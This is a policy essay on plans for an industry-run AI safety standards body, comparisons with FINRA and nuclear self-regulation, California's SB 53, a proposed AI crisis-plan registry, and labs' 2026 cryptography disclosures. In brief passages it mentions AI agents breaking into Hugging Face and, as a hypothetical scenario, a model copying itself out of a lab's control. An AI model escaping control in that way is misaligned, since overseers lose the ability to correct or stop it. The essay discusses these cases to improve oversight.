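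His essay prompted private talks among the three labs, according to a CNN report cited by Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for labs to coordinate.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that labs should slow down so that safety work could keep up. He was worried that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that a more capable group of agents than the one that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

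1. Each lab gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

SAFA belongs to the second step. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination between labs would be "legally challenging" without government support.

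Opposition appeared within days. On 13 September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The next day *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

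The labs originally wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the White House had considered a regulator run jointly with industry, but the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were doing so without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

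OpenAI was also asking Washington to lead a global push for standards on AI systems that improve themselves. SAFA could supply a first draft, though other governments might hesitate to adopt rules written by three American companies.

Five days after the SAFA report, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Meta and Nvidia signed, which suggests their chiefs object less to audits than to a regulatory body. The White House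 was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Legal force could give SAFA the federal support it had failed to get.

As of early December, the three labs do not seem to have announced SAFA's launch, leaders or rules. Amodei had meanwhile turned to legislation, and on 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI may improve itself, and pace development more generally. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine frontier models, and that the government could block a training run as well as a release. SAFA might become one of the licensed testers, but the government would hold the decisive power.

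Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but, as Parekh points out, they didn't say who would enforce them. Two of SAFA's three founders therefore want some form of shared restraint, but only one has asked for an agency that could impose it.

### What SAFA would do

People familiar with the plan told The Information that SAFA would have four functions. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how labs report safety and security incidents, spell out what labs must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors.

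Spelling out labs' promises could matter a great deal. A lab that promises to "test for dangerous capabilities" can decide which capabilities to test, how long to let the model try, and whether to test before or after its own staff start using it. Two labs could both keep the promise while doing very different amounts of work. A standard could set a minimum for each of these choices, which would make it easier to see which labs had fallen short of it.

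Certifying auditors would address a conflict of interest. A lab that hires its own auditor can pick one known to be lenient, so auditors who want more work have a reason to earn that reputation. SAFA could refuse to certify an auditor who lacked the skill or had close ties to the lab. But the labs would probably also pay for SAFA, so someone independent would need to check how it chose which auditors to certify.

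Much else was undecided:

- **Enforcement.** The founders had not said what SAFA could do to a lab that broke its rules.
- **Membership.** They had not settled who could join, or on what terms.
- **The definition of a frontier model.** SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. The first round would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, unless their models became capable enough.
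- **Testing.** CAISI already examines frontier models, but some members of the working group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They wanted SAFA to add tests of its own, and had not agreed how the two would divide the work.

The definition could be based on how much computing power a lab used to train a model, which regulators can easily measure, but a developer might find a way to build something just as dangerous with less. A definition based on what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the definition covers it. SAFA could combine the two by giving a quick screening test to any model trained with more than a modest amount of computing power, and a full evaluation to those that do well on it.

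The working group was also considering candidates for SAFA's top posts, some of whom it had not yet approached. The candidates included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. A leadership team with ties to both parties could help SAFA survive a change of government.

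Two of the possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to find experts without conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes runs METR, an independent evaluator that Amodei named as the kind of organization he wants inside the labs. If she advised SAFA while it certified auditors, she would have a say over METR and its competitors. Paul Christiano advises CAISI but also sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject very well, and SAFA could still use their advice if it kept them out of decisions about their own organizations.

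### How FINRA binds brokerage firms

A 1938 law allowed brokers to form associations that write and enforce rules under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. FINRA, the successor to the main association formed under that law, took its present form in 2007 and oversees more than 3,000 firms.

FINRA's power begins with compulsory membership. A firm generally has to register with the SEC and join FINRA to buy and sell securities for the American public. If it resigned to escape an inconvenient rule, it would have to give up most of its business. It also knows that its competitors have to follow the same rule.

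FINRA's staff inspect firms and can demand records and testimony. If they find a violation and the firm disputes it, a panel hears the case and can impose a fine, a suspension or expulsion. A brokerage fined $2 million cannot just refuse to pay, because FINRA could suspend or expel it and cut off income worth far more. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

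FINRA has to submit proposed rule changes to the SEC, which normally invites public comment and can reject the changes. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA gets most of its money from the firms it regulates, but its board has more public members than industry ones.

This did not always keep the industry in check. In 1994 two economists showed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted the prices of many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and cost investors money. Two years later, the SEC concluded that the dealers' association that preceded FINRA had failed to police the dealers because they had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. The SEC could demand this because it supervised the association. If labs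 gained the same influence over SAFA, no agency would be responsible for detecting it.

A 2024 court case suggests that SAFA could not simply copy FINRA's harshest penalty, expulsion. When FINRA tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court ordered it to wait until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private organization probably could not force a firm out of business on its own authority. If Congress let SAFA ban a lab from selling its models, a federal agency would probably have to make the final decision.

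### How nuclear plant owners inspect one another

The American nuclear industry has a self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), that relies much less on formal penalties. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that owned other reactors realized that one more accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so they founded INPO before the end of the year. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

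About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends around two weeks at each site. They watch operators at work, interview staff and look for problems. The team is hard to fool because many of its members run similar equipment at their own plants, and they take good ideas back with them. INPO then rates the plant and gives its managers a confidential report.

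The chief executives learn one another's ratings at a yearly meeting. A poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of peers whose companies would also suffer if that executive's company had an accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

Insurance adds a financial reason to cooperate. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal rules require an owner to carry about $1 billion in insurance for cleaning up its own site, so losing cover would threaten its licence. Another law may require every owner to contribute more than $150 million per reactor after a serious accident anywhere in the country. A company with ten reactors could therefore owe over $1.5 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

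The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up INPO's oversight with its power to shut a plant down. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. The assessment might have had less effect if the plant had still been running.

Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the two decades after Three Mile Island. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules in those years, and nobody can confidently separate the two effects.

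Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that labs compete for the same customers and staff, so an inspector from another lab could learn things worth a great deal of money. In INPO's early years, most electricity companies were local monopolies that could usually pass the cost of safety on to their customers. An engineer who warned another plant about a faulty valve gave away nothing of commercial value.

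### Which of these levers SAFA has

| | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, as planned in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to join | Federal law | Insurance, and pressure from the rest of the industry | Choice, so far |
| Inspection | FINRA's own examiners | INPO staff and people from other plants | Outside testers and certified auditors, possibly SAFA's own tests |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Bad ratings and higher premiums | Not decided |
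| Government behind it | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | The NRC can close a plant | None |

SAFA therefore has the beginnings of an inspection system and little else. Karpf (2026), in *...Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this objection to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks take supervisors seriously because the government can impose severe penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can report a broken promise, but no regulator can punish the company for breaking it.

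The founders could create some pressure by themselves. SAFA could rate each lab's safety practices and read the ratings to all the chief executives once a year, as INPO does. This would cost almost nothing and would not require anyone to share trade secrets. It might work fairly well on labs that want to recruit people who care about safety. Amodei describes similar pressure when he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them.

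Members could also agree to penalties in a contract. Suppose each lab deposits $50 million, which SAFA may keep if the lab breaks a rule or leaves to avoid a penalty. A lab that could save $10 million by skipping an audit would do better to pay for the audit. But if a rule delayed a new model by a month and cost the lab $200 million in sales, the lab would lose less by giving up the deposit. Contracts could therefore enforce cheap precautions, but probably not the expensive ones that matter most in a race.

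Insurers and large customers could also give labs a commercial reason to get a certified audit. A bank, for example, could buy AI services only from labs that have one. But AI labs do not currently share insurance costs the way nuclear operators do. A law that made every frontier lab help pay for the damage from a catastrophe at any one of them would give each a strong reason to inspect the others.

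### The objections, and how the founders answer them

Critics worry most that the labs would write rules to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for restraint. Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

The labs' best reply is that they asked for federal oversight first, and the White House told them to agree among themselves. Amodei has since proposed that an agency should be able to stop a lab's training run, which suggests he isn't trying to avoid regulation. Hassabis's reason for industry funding is also sound, since a tester without enough computing power would miss problems. These replies are some evidence of the founders' intentions, which could change with a new chief executive or poor financial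 results. They don't show how SAFA itself would resist pressure from the companies that pay for it.

Gomez accepts that AI needs safeguards, but objects on competition grounds to letting the dominant labs decide what those safeguards are and who takes part. People in the industry also fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models. The cost alone could be a problem for smaller developers. If testing and auditing a model costs $10 million, a lab with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a developer with $50 million spends 20%. Some rules could be a bigger problem than the cost. For example, a developer cannot meet a requirement to withdraw a model after a serious incident if thousands of people have already downloaded it.

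The plan partly addresses this by exempting models below the capability threshold. That protects small developers until one of them builds a powerful model, which the public has good reason to want tested because nobody can recall an open model. SAFA could base its fees on revenue and give open-model developers some seats on the committees that write the tests. If it doesn't, they may prefer a rival group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Competing bodies might produce better tests, but a lab that disliked one body's standards could also move to the other, which a brokerage regulated by FINRA cannot do.

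Antitrust law gives the founders a practical reason to include their rivals. In 1980 steel companies recruited 230 people to join the private association that writes America's electrical code, and the recruits helped vote down the use of plastic pipe for wiring by 394 to 390. A manufacturer of plastic pipe sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. An open-model developer might bring a similar case if SAFA's founders wrote a test that only closed models could pass. A 2004 law limits the damages a standards organization can face if it is open, balances different interests and allows appeals, but the law doesn't protect the companies that take part.

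SAFA can probably write testing rules without new legislation, but an agreement to delay models would need the government support that Amodei mentioned. The labs are therefore least free to agree on the measures most likely to slow a dangerous race.

Civil society has no confirmed place in the plan. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects that a few executives and officials are making decisions about a dangerous technology in private. She cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and argues that any system for governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and thinks that slower progress would leave more time for public debate, but debate would not give the public a vote on SAFA's rules. The founders could follow FINRA and give members of the public a majority on the board.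 The Partnership on AI's experience suggests that outsiders also need something they can withhold, and the right to block an auditor's certification would be a reasonable start.

A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum raised the more general doubt that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding a new organization, without solving the problem. SAFA's founders could best answer this by publishing a rule that at least one of them finds burdensome to follow.

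### Could California make the rules binding?

State law could provide some of the legal force that SAFA lacks. In 2025 California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law.

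Two provisions of SB 53 could give SAFA's standards some legal force. A company's framework has to describe how it takes account of "industry-consensus best practices", along with national and international standards. SAFA's standards might well count, in which case Meta would have to describe its approach to them even if it never joined. A company also breaks the law by failing to follow its own framework. If a lab promised in its framework to have a SAFA-certified auditor examine every new model, it could face a penalty for skipping the audit.

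But the lab could leave that promise out, or remove it later by publishing a new version with a justification. The penalties are also small. In the earlier example of three labs and a $10 million safeguard, each lab was $4 million better off without the safeguard, so the state would have to prove at least five violations by a lab to make skipping it the more expensive choice. SB 53 also doesn't require an independent audit. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June that every frontier developer be required to engage at least one qualified outside evaluator, which would go beyond what California and New York require.

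California could close this gap by requiring an audit from an approved auditor and letting a state agency decide which bodies may approve auditors. SAFA, a university or a rival industry group could apply for that role. The agency should be able to reject SAFA's rules, as the SEC can reject FINRA's. Otherwise, three companies would in effect be writing state law. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, had a similar structure and offered certified developers some protection against lawsuits. Amodei now opposes such protection, arguing that obeying AI regulations should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this argument with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

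A rule in one large state could have effects elsewhere, because a lab is unlikely to build a separate, less carefully tested model for the other 49 states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. As a modest example, if California and SAFA adopted the same incident report form, a lab would have little reason to design another for New York or the EU.

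Congress could undo all of this by overriding state law, and President Trump has already signed an order meant to curb state AI rules. Anthropic's June proposal would have let states regulate matters such as child safety, but not the specific safety functions covered by a federal law. By November, Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. This matters for SAFA because, under the June version, a weak federal law could stop California from requiring audits. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a federal law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so California is more likely than Congress to act soon.

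### Who SAFA would serve

The labs would probably pay for most of SAFA. FINRA's members pay for it too, so this need not prevent SAFA from working, but brokerages must belong to FINRA and cannot threaten to take their fees elsewhere. SAFA's founders should at least commit their money several years in advance and let a board they do not control decide how to spend it.

As planned, SAFA would answer only to the companies that created it. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it would fail Guston's test of separate accountability to two sides. Giving a state agency the power to reject SAFA's rules would be the quickest way to make it accountable to a second side, though a federal agency would be better.

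An auditor's certificate could be the Authority's most useful shared product. A lab could show one to customers, an insurer could ask for one before setting a premium, and a state could accept one as evidence that a company had kept its promises. All three could use the certificate without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

At present, a lab that ignored SAFA would risk some criticism from its competitors but would keep its models, its customers and its right to sell. By contrast, a brokerage that leaves FINRA has to stop dealing with the public.

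## A registry of crisis response plans: a design not yet built

SAFA's founders want its tests and audits to catch a dangerous model before release. In a March 2026 paper, Mengesha argued that most AI safety policy has the same aim, and that labs, governments and other companies have barely planned how they would respond together if prevention failed. He proposed a Scenario Response Registry, where they would all file crisis plans in advance, but nobody seems to have built one.

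Mengesha thinks prevention still does the most to reduce the very worst risks, and he does not want less of it, but he argues that even reliable safeguards eventually fail. If 100 serious failures threaten in a year and safeguards have a 99% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%.

The labs' policies name the people who can withhold a model and the evidence they need. But they treat each hazard separately and mostly cover each company's own decisions. Mengesha gives examples that fall between the hazard categories, such as a cyberattack that disables biosafety controls at a research laboratory, or a model that copies itself out of a lab's control but fails to improve itself. In the second case, the lab, the cloud company whose servers hold the copy and the government might be discussing what to do for the first time.

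Other dangerous fields make some of these arrangements before a crisis. The US government assigns each critical industry a lead agency that regularly brings the industry's owners and operators together. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time. Nuclear officials use a common scale for the seriousness of an accident, so they do not have to argue about terms during one. The Frontier Model Forum's draft severity scale is an early attempt to do the same for AI, but it covers only jailbreaks.

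### How the registry would work

An independent technical panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then each file an "if-then" plan for the scenarios that concern them. A plan would give the threshold for acting, the action and the staff or money set aside for it. Filings would be dated and follow a standard form so the public authority running the registry could compare them.

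Comparing the plans is the most useful step, because plans that look sensible individually could together delay the response by a day. In the case of the escaped model, the lab might expect the cloud company to shut down the servers within an hour. The cloud company might require a written request from the customer who rented them, who could be a criminal or the model itself. The agency might expect the lab to call it first, while the lab intends to call its lawyers.

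The authority would point out such gaps and suggest changes, and the participants would rehearse the scenario in a drill. Lessons from drills and real incidents would go back into the library. The participants would not have to agree on how likely the scenario is. A lab that thinks it far-fetched and an official who expects it next year can still each write down what they would do, so a scenario could work as a boundary object.

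Mengesha would attach money and privileges to the plans to make them credible. A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. It might also post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Later scores could affect how often auditors visit and how much capital the company must hold.

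### What the threshold experiments support

Mengesha's main experimental evidence comes from the common-fund games, in which cooperation collapses when players do not know how much the group has to pay to avoid a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) report in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* that cooperation holds up when players are unsure only how bad the loss will be. In theory, cooperation should succeed when the uncertainty is below a certain level and fail when it is above that level.

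A hypothetical game shows where such a line comes from. Ten players can buy tokens for $1 each, and each player loses $30 if the group buys too few. If the players know that the group needs exactly 100 tokens and the others have bought 90, the last player should spend $10 to avoid losing $30. In a second version, the players know only a range for the number needed, and every number in that range is equally likely.

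| Tokens needed | Fall in the risk from one more token | Value to the buyer | Value to all ten players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | 10 percentage points | $3.00 | $30 |
| 85 to 115 | 3.3 percentage points | $1.00 | $10 |
| 50 to 150 | 1 percentage point | $0.30 | $3 |

A token is worth more to its buyer than it costs if the range is less than 30 tokens wide, as the narrow range is. With the wide range, a token is worth only 30 cents to its buyer, so each player free rides even though the group would gain $3 for every dollar spent.

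Cooperation collapsed only when the location of the threshold was uncertain, so Mengesha slightly overstates the result when he writes that uncertainty about its consequences also has this effect. This is mildly good news, because labs and governments would not have to agree on how bad an AI disaster would be before they could cooperate to prevent one.

A bigger problem is that he attributes the collapse to doubts about what the others will do. In the bottom row of the table, even a player who knew exactly what everyone else would do would keep the dollar. Labs would learn one another's plans from a registry, but not how capable a model must be to become intolerably dangerous. The experiments therefore do more to explain why labs underinvest in prevention than to support the registry.

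They do support the bonds. In related experiments, players proposed a target for the group, then pledged their own contributions. Players who knew the threshold paid roughly what they had pledged. Those who didn't know it pledged less than their own targets required, then paid even less. A registry that only collected promises might get similar results.

Students playing for small sums are a rough guide to companies and states. Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell the players in an earlier experiment that it was about the climate, and argued that its results therefore apply to other dangerous thresholds. The players' opinions on climate policy can't explain those results, but a student still has much less at stake than a lab. The students also knew the odds, which nobody knows for AI, and approaching the threshold gained them only the money they saved, whereas a lab can earn billions from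 a more capable model. Both differences probably make cooperation between labs harder. But a few labs deal with one another for years and can sign contracts, and governments can fine them. The direction of the result probably holds for labs too, because it follows from simple incentives, but the games can't be used to predict how often labs would cooperate.

### A week of warnings about encryption

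In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced a discovery that would have made a good scenario for the registry. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had promptly told the US government about the weaknesses and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

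Much of the confusion came from Anthropic's second discovery, a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. Several "post-quantum" standards, meant to withstand future quantum computers, are based on this kind of cryptography. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) is a new group of outside experts. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from practical.

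| Date | Who told whom |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Anthropic and OpenAI report the weaknesses in current cryptography to the US government |
| 16 November | Anthropic shares its separate lattice results with several outside cryptographers |
| 28–29 November | Rumours of a breakthrough spread online, and CIRG becomes publicly known |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes the lattice results, and CIRG publishes its assessment |
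| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) tells operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, and eight technology companies back a faster move |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirms that the discovery is real and separate from the lattice results |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say publicly that they found the weaknesses |

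The warnings on 2 December were hard to interpret. The NSA urged operators to "immediately accelerate", while a joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice research. Cloudflare's chief executive wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and told people to assume that it affected the two most common kinds of public-key encryption, according to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Bitcoin fell sharply that week and cybersecurity shares rose sharply, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

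The companies have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods or exact discovery dates. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither they nor the government has said whether the flaws only weaken the algorithms or break them. The public also does not know how long the government had known, whether the two labs warned each other, who briefed Cloudflare, or which banks and other labs had any warning. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Britain learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, but no one has disclosed when.

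Plans filed beforehand could have helped without revealing the secrets. They might have covered the scenario "an AI model finds a flaw in widely used cryptography". Each lab's plan would have listed whom it would tell and in what order, and the agencies' plans would have included a draft of the first public notice. Someone comparing the plans could have asked what would happen if a lab published related research in the same week. One sentence on 2 December saying that the warning had nothing to do with the lattice results would have prevented much confusion. The British agency said so a day later, and the two companies three days later.

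Filed plans could also have arranged an independent check. Outside cryptographers had two weeks to study the lattice results and could explain on the day of publication why nobody needed to panic. But the public had only the word of governments and the companies about the secret discovery. A plan could have named a few cryptographers with security clearance to examine such a finding and confirm its severity. CIRG might be able to supply them. However, Otto (2026) notes in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's website did not explain how it chooses incidents or whether it has any formal authority. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity, and the researcher who announced it works at Anthropic but said it was not an Anthropic group.

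A registry would not have stopped the rumours, and much of the response went well without one. Two fierce competitors reported their findings, agreed on a public statement and brought forward their own switch to post-quantum methods to the first half of 2027. However, their systems depend on the same cryptography as everyone else's, so they had a strong reason to cooperate. The episode supports using shared plans to avoid confusion, but it gives little reason to think that a lab would follow its plan if doing so meant losing its lead.

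### Would the plans be worth anything?

Companies may refuse to file useful plans. Mengesha accepts that vagueness helps them bargain with regulators and rivals, and relies on the rewards he proposes to outweigh that advantage. Government contracts are the most promising reward, since they are worth a lot to most labs and agencies already set conditions for them. Access to public computing power would matter little to a company that owns huge data centres. Lighter regulation is a risky reward, because a lab could earn it just by writing a good document.

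A lab may also lose nothing by breaking the promises in its filing. The bonds are meant to give it a reason to keep them, but like the deposits SAFA might hold, they would enforce only actions that cost less than the bond. The lab would also write its own trigger, and if it promised to act on "clear evidence of serious harm", it could argue about the word "clear" until the crisis was over. A careful lab with a precise trigger would be more likely to lose its bond than a careless one with a vague trigger, so the authority would have to reject vague plans. It would also need to let a company depart from its plan in an unforeseen emergency, since following the wrong plan could make things worse. Drills may be a better test than bonds, because they would make it hard for a company to hide that it never set aside the staff it promised.

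Plans could reveal secrets too, such as the point at which a lab would shut a service down. Mengesha would let many people read the scenarios but restrict the filings to the companies and agencies that need them. This is sensible and would have been enough in the cryptography case, where a plan could list whom to call without naming an algorithm. But the authority would hold a collection of plans that hostile governments would want to steal, and outsiders could not check whether the plans were any good. Rivals that exchanged plans to suspend their products could also face the antitrust problems that the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement is meant to avoid.

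Mengesha himself recognizes further dangers. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, perhaps under pressure from companies or from officials who want more power. Companies might file plans they cannot carry out, and everyone might feel safer than they should. He replies that an imperfect registry now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions learn by practising. This is convincing for drills, which are cheap and easy to change, but less so for lighter regulation, which companies would fight to keep even if their plans turned out to be worthless.

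### Who could run it

No authority has a mandate over all the companies and governments involved. Mengesha therefore proposes starting small, with a national registry, an arrangement between two countries such as the US and Britain, or a group of willing labs. The registries could have different rules as long as their procedures were compatible enough to connect later. A first version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review their plans, and regular exercises.

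In the United States, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, could organize a first exercise. It adopted its charter in October 2026 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), and the Director of National Intelligence chairs it. In early December it got six companies to promise to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Those promises are voluntary, and none covers what the companies would do together in a crisis.

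The task force has the labs' attention and can handle classified material. But it depends on one president, and foreign governments may not want to show their plans to an American intelligence chief. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helped issue the December warning, would be a better permanent home for the registry. It already works with the companies that run power grids and other critical systems, and the labs would need to reach those companies in many of the scenarios.

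Mengesha does not say who would pay for the registry. The authority would need only a small staff, which taxpayers could fund, while the companies would bear the larger cost of keeping people and equipment ready. The registry would answer to the government that set it up. The independent panel would provide some balance only if labs and civil society could each block an appointment to it. The registry's shared product would be the scenarios and a set of comparable plans. A company that ignored a voluntary registry would lose any rewards for taking part, and its competitors would have to guess what it would do in an emergency.
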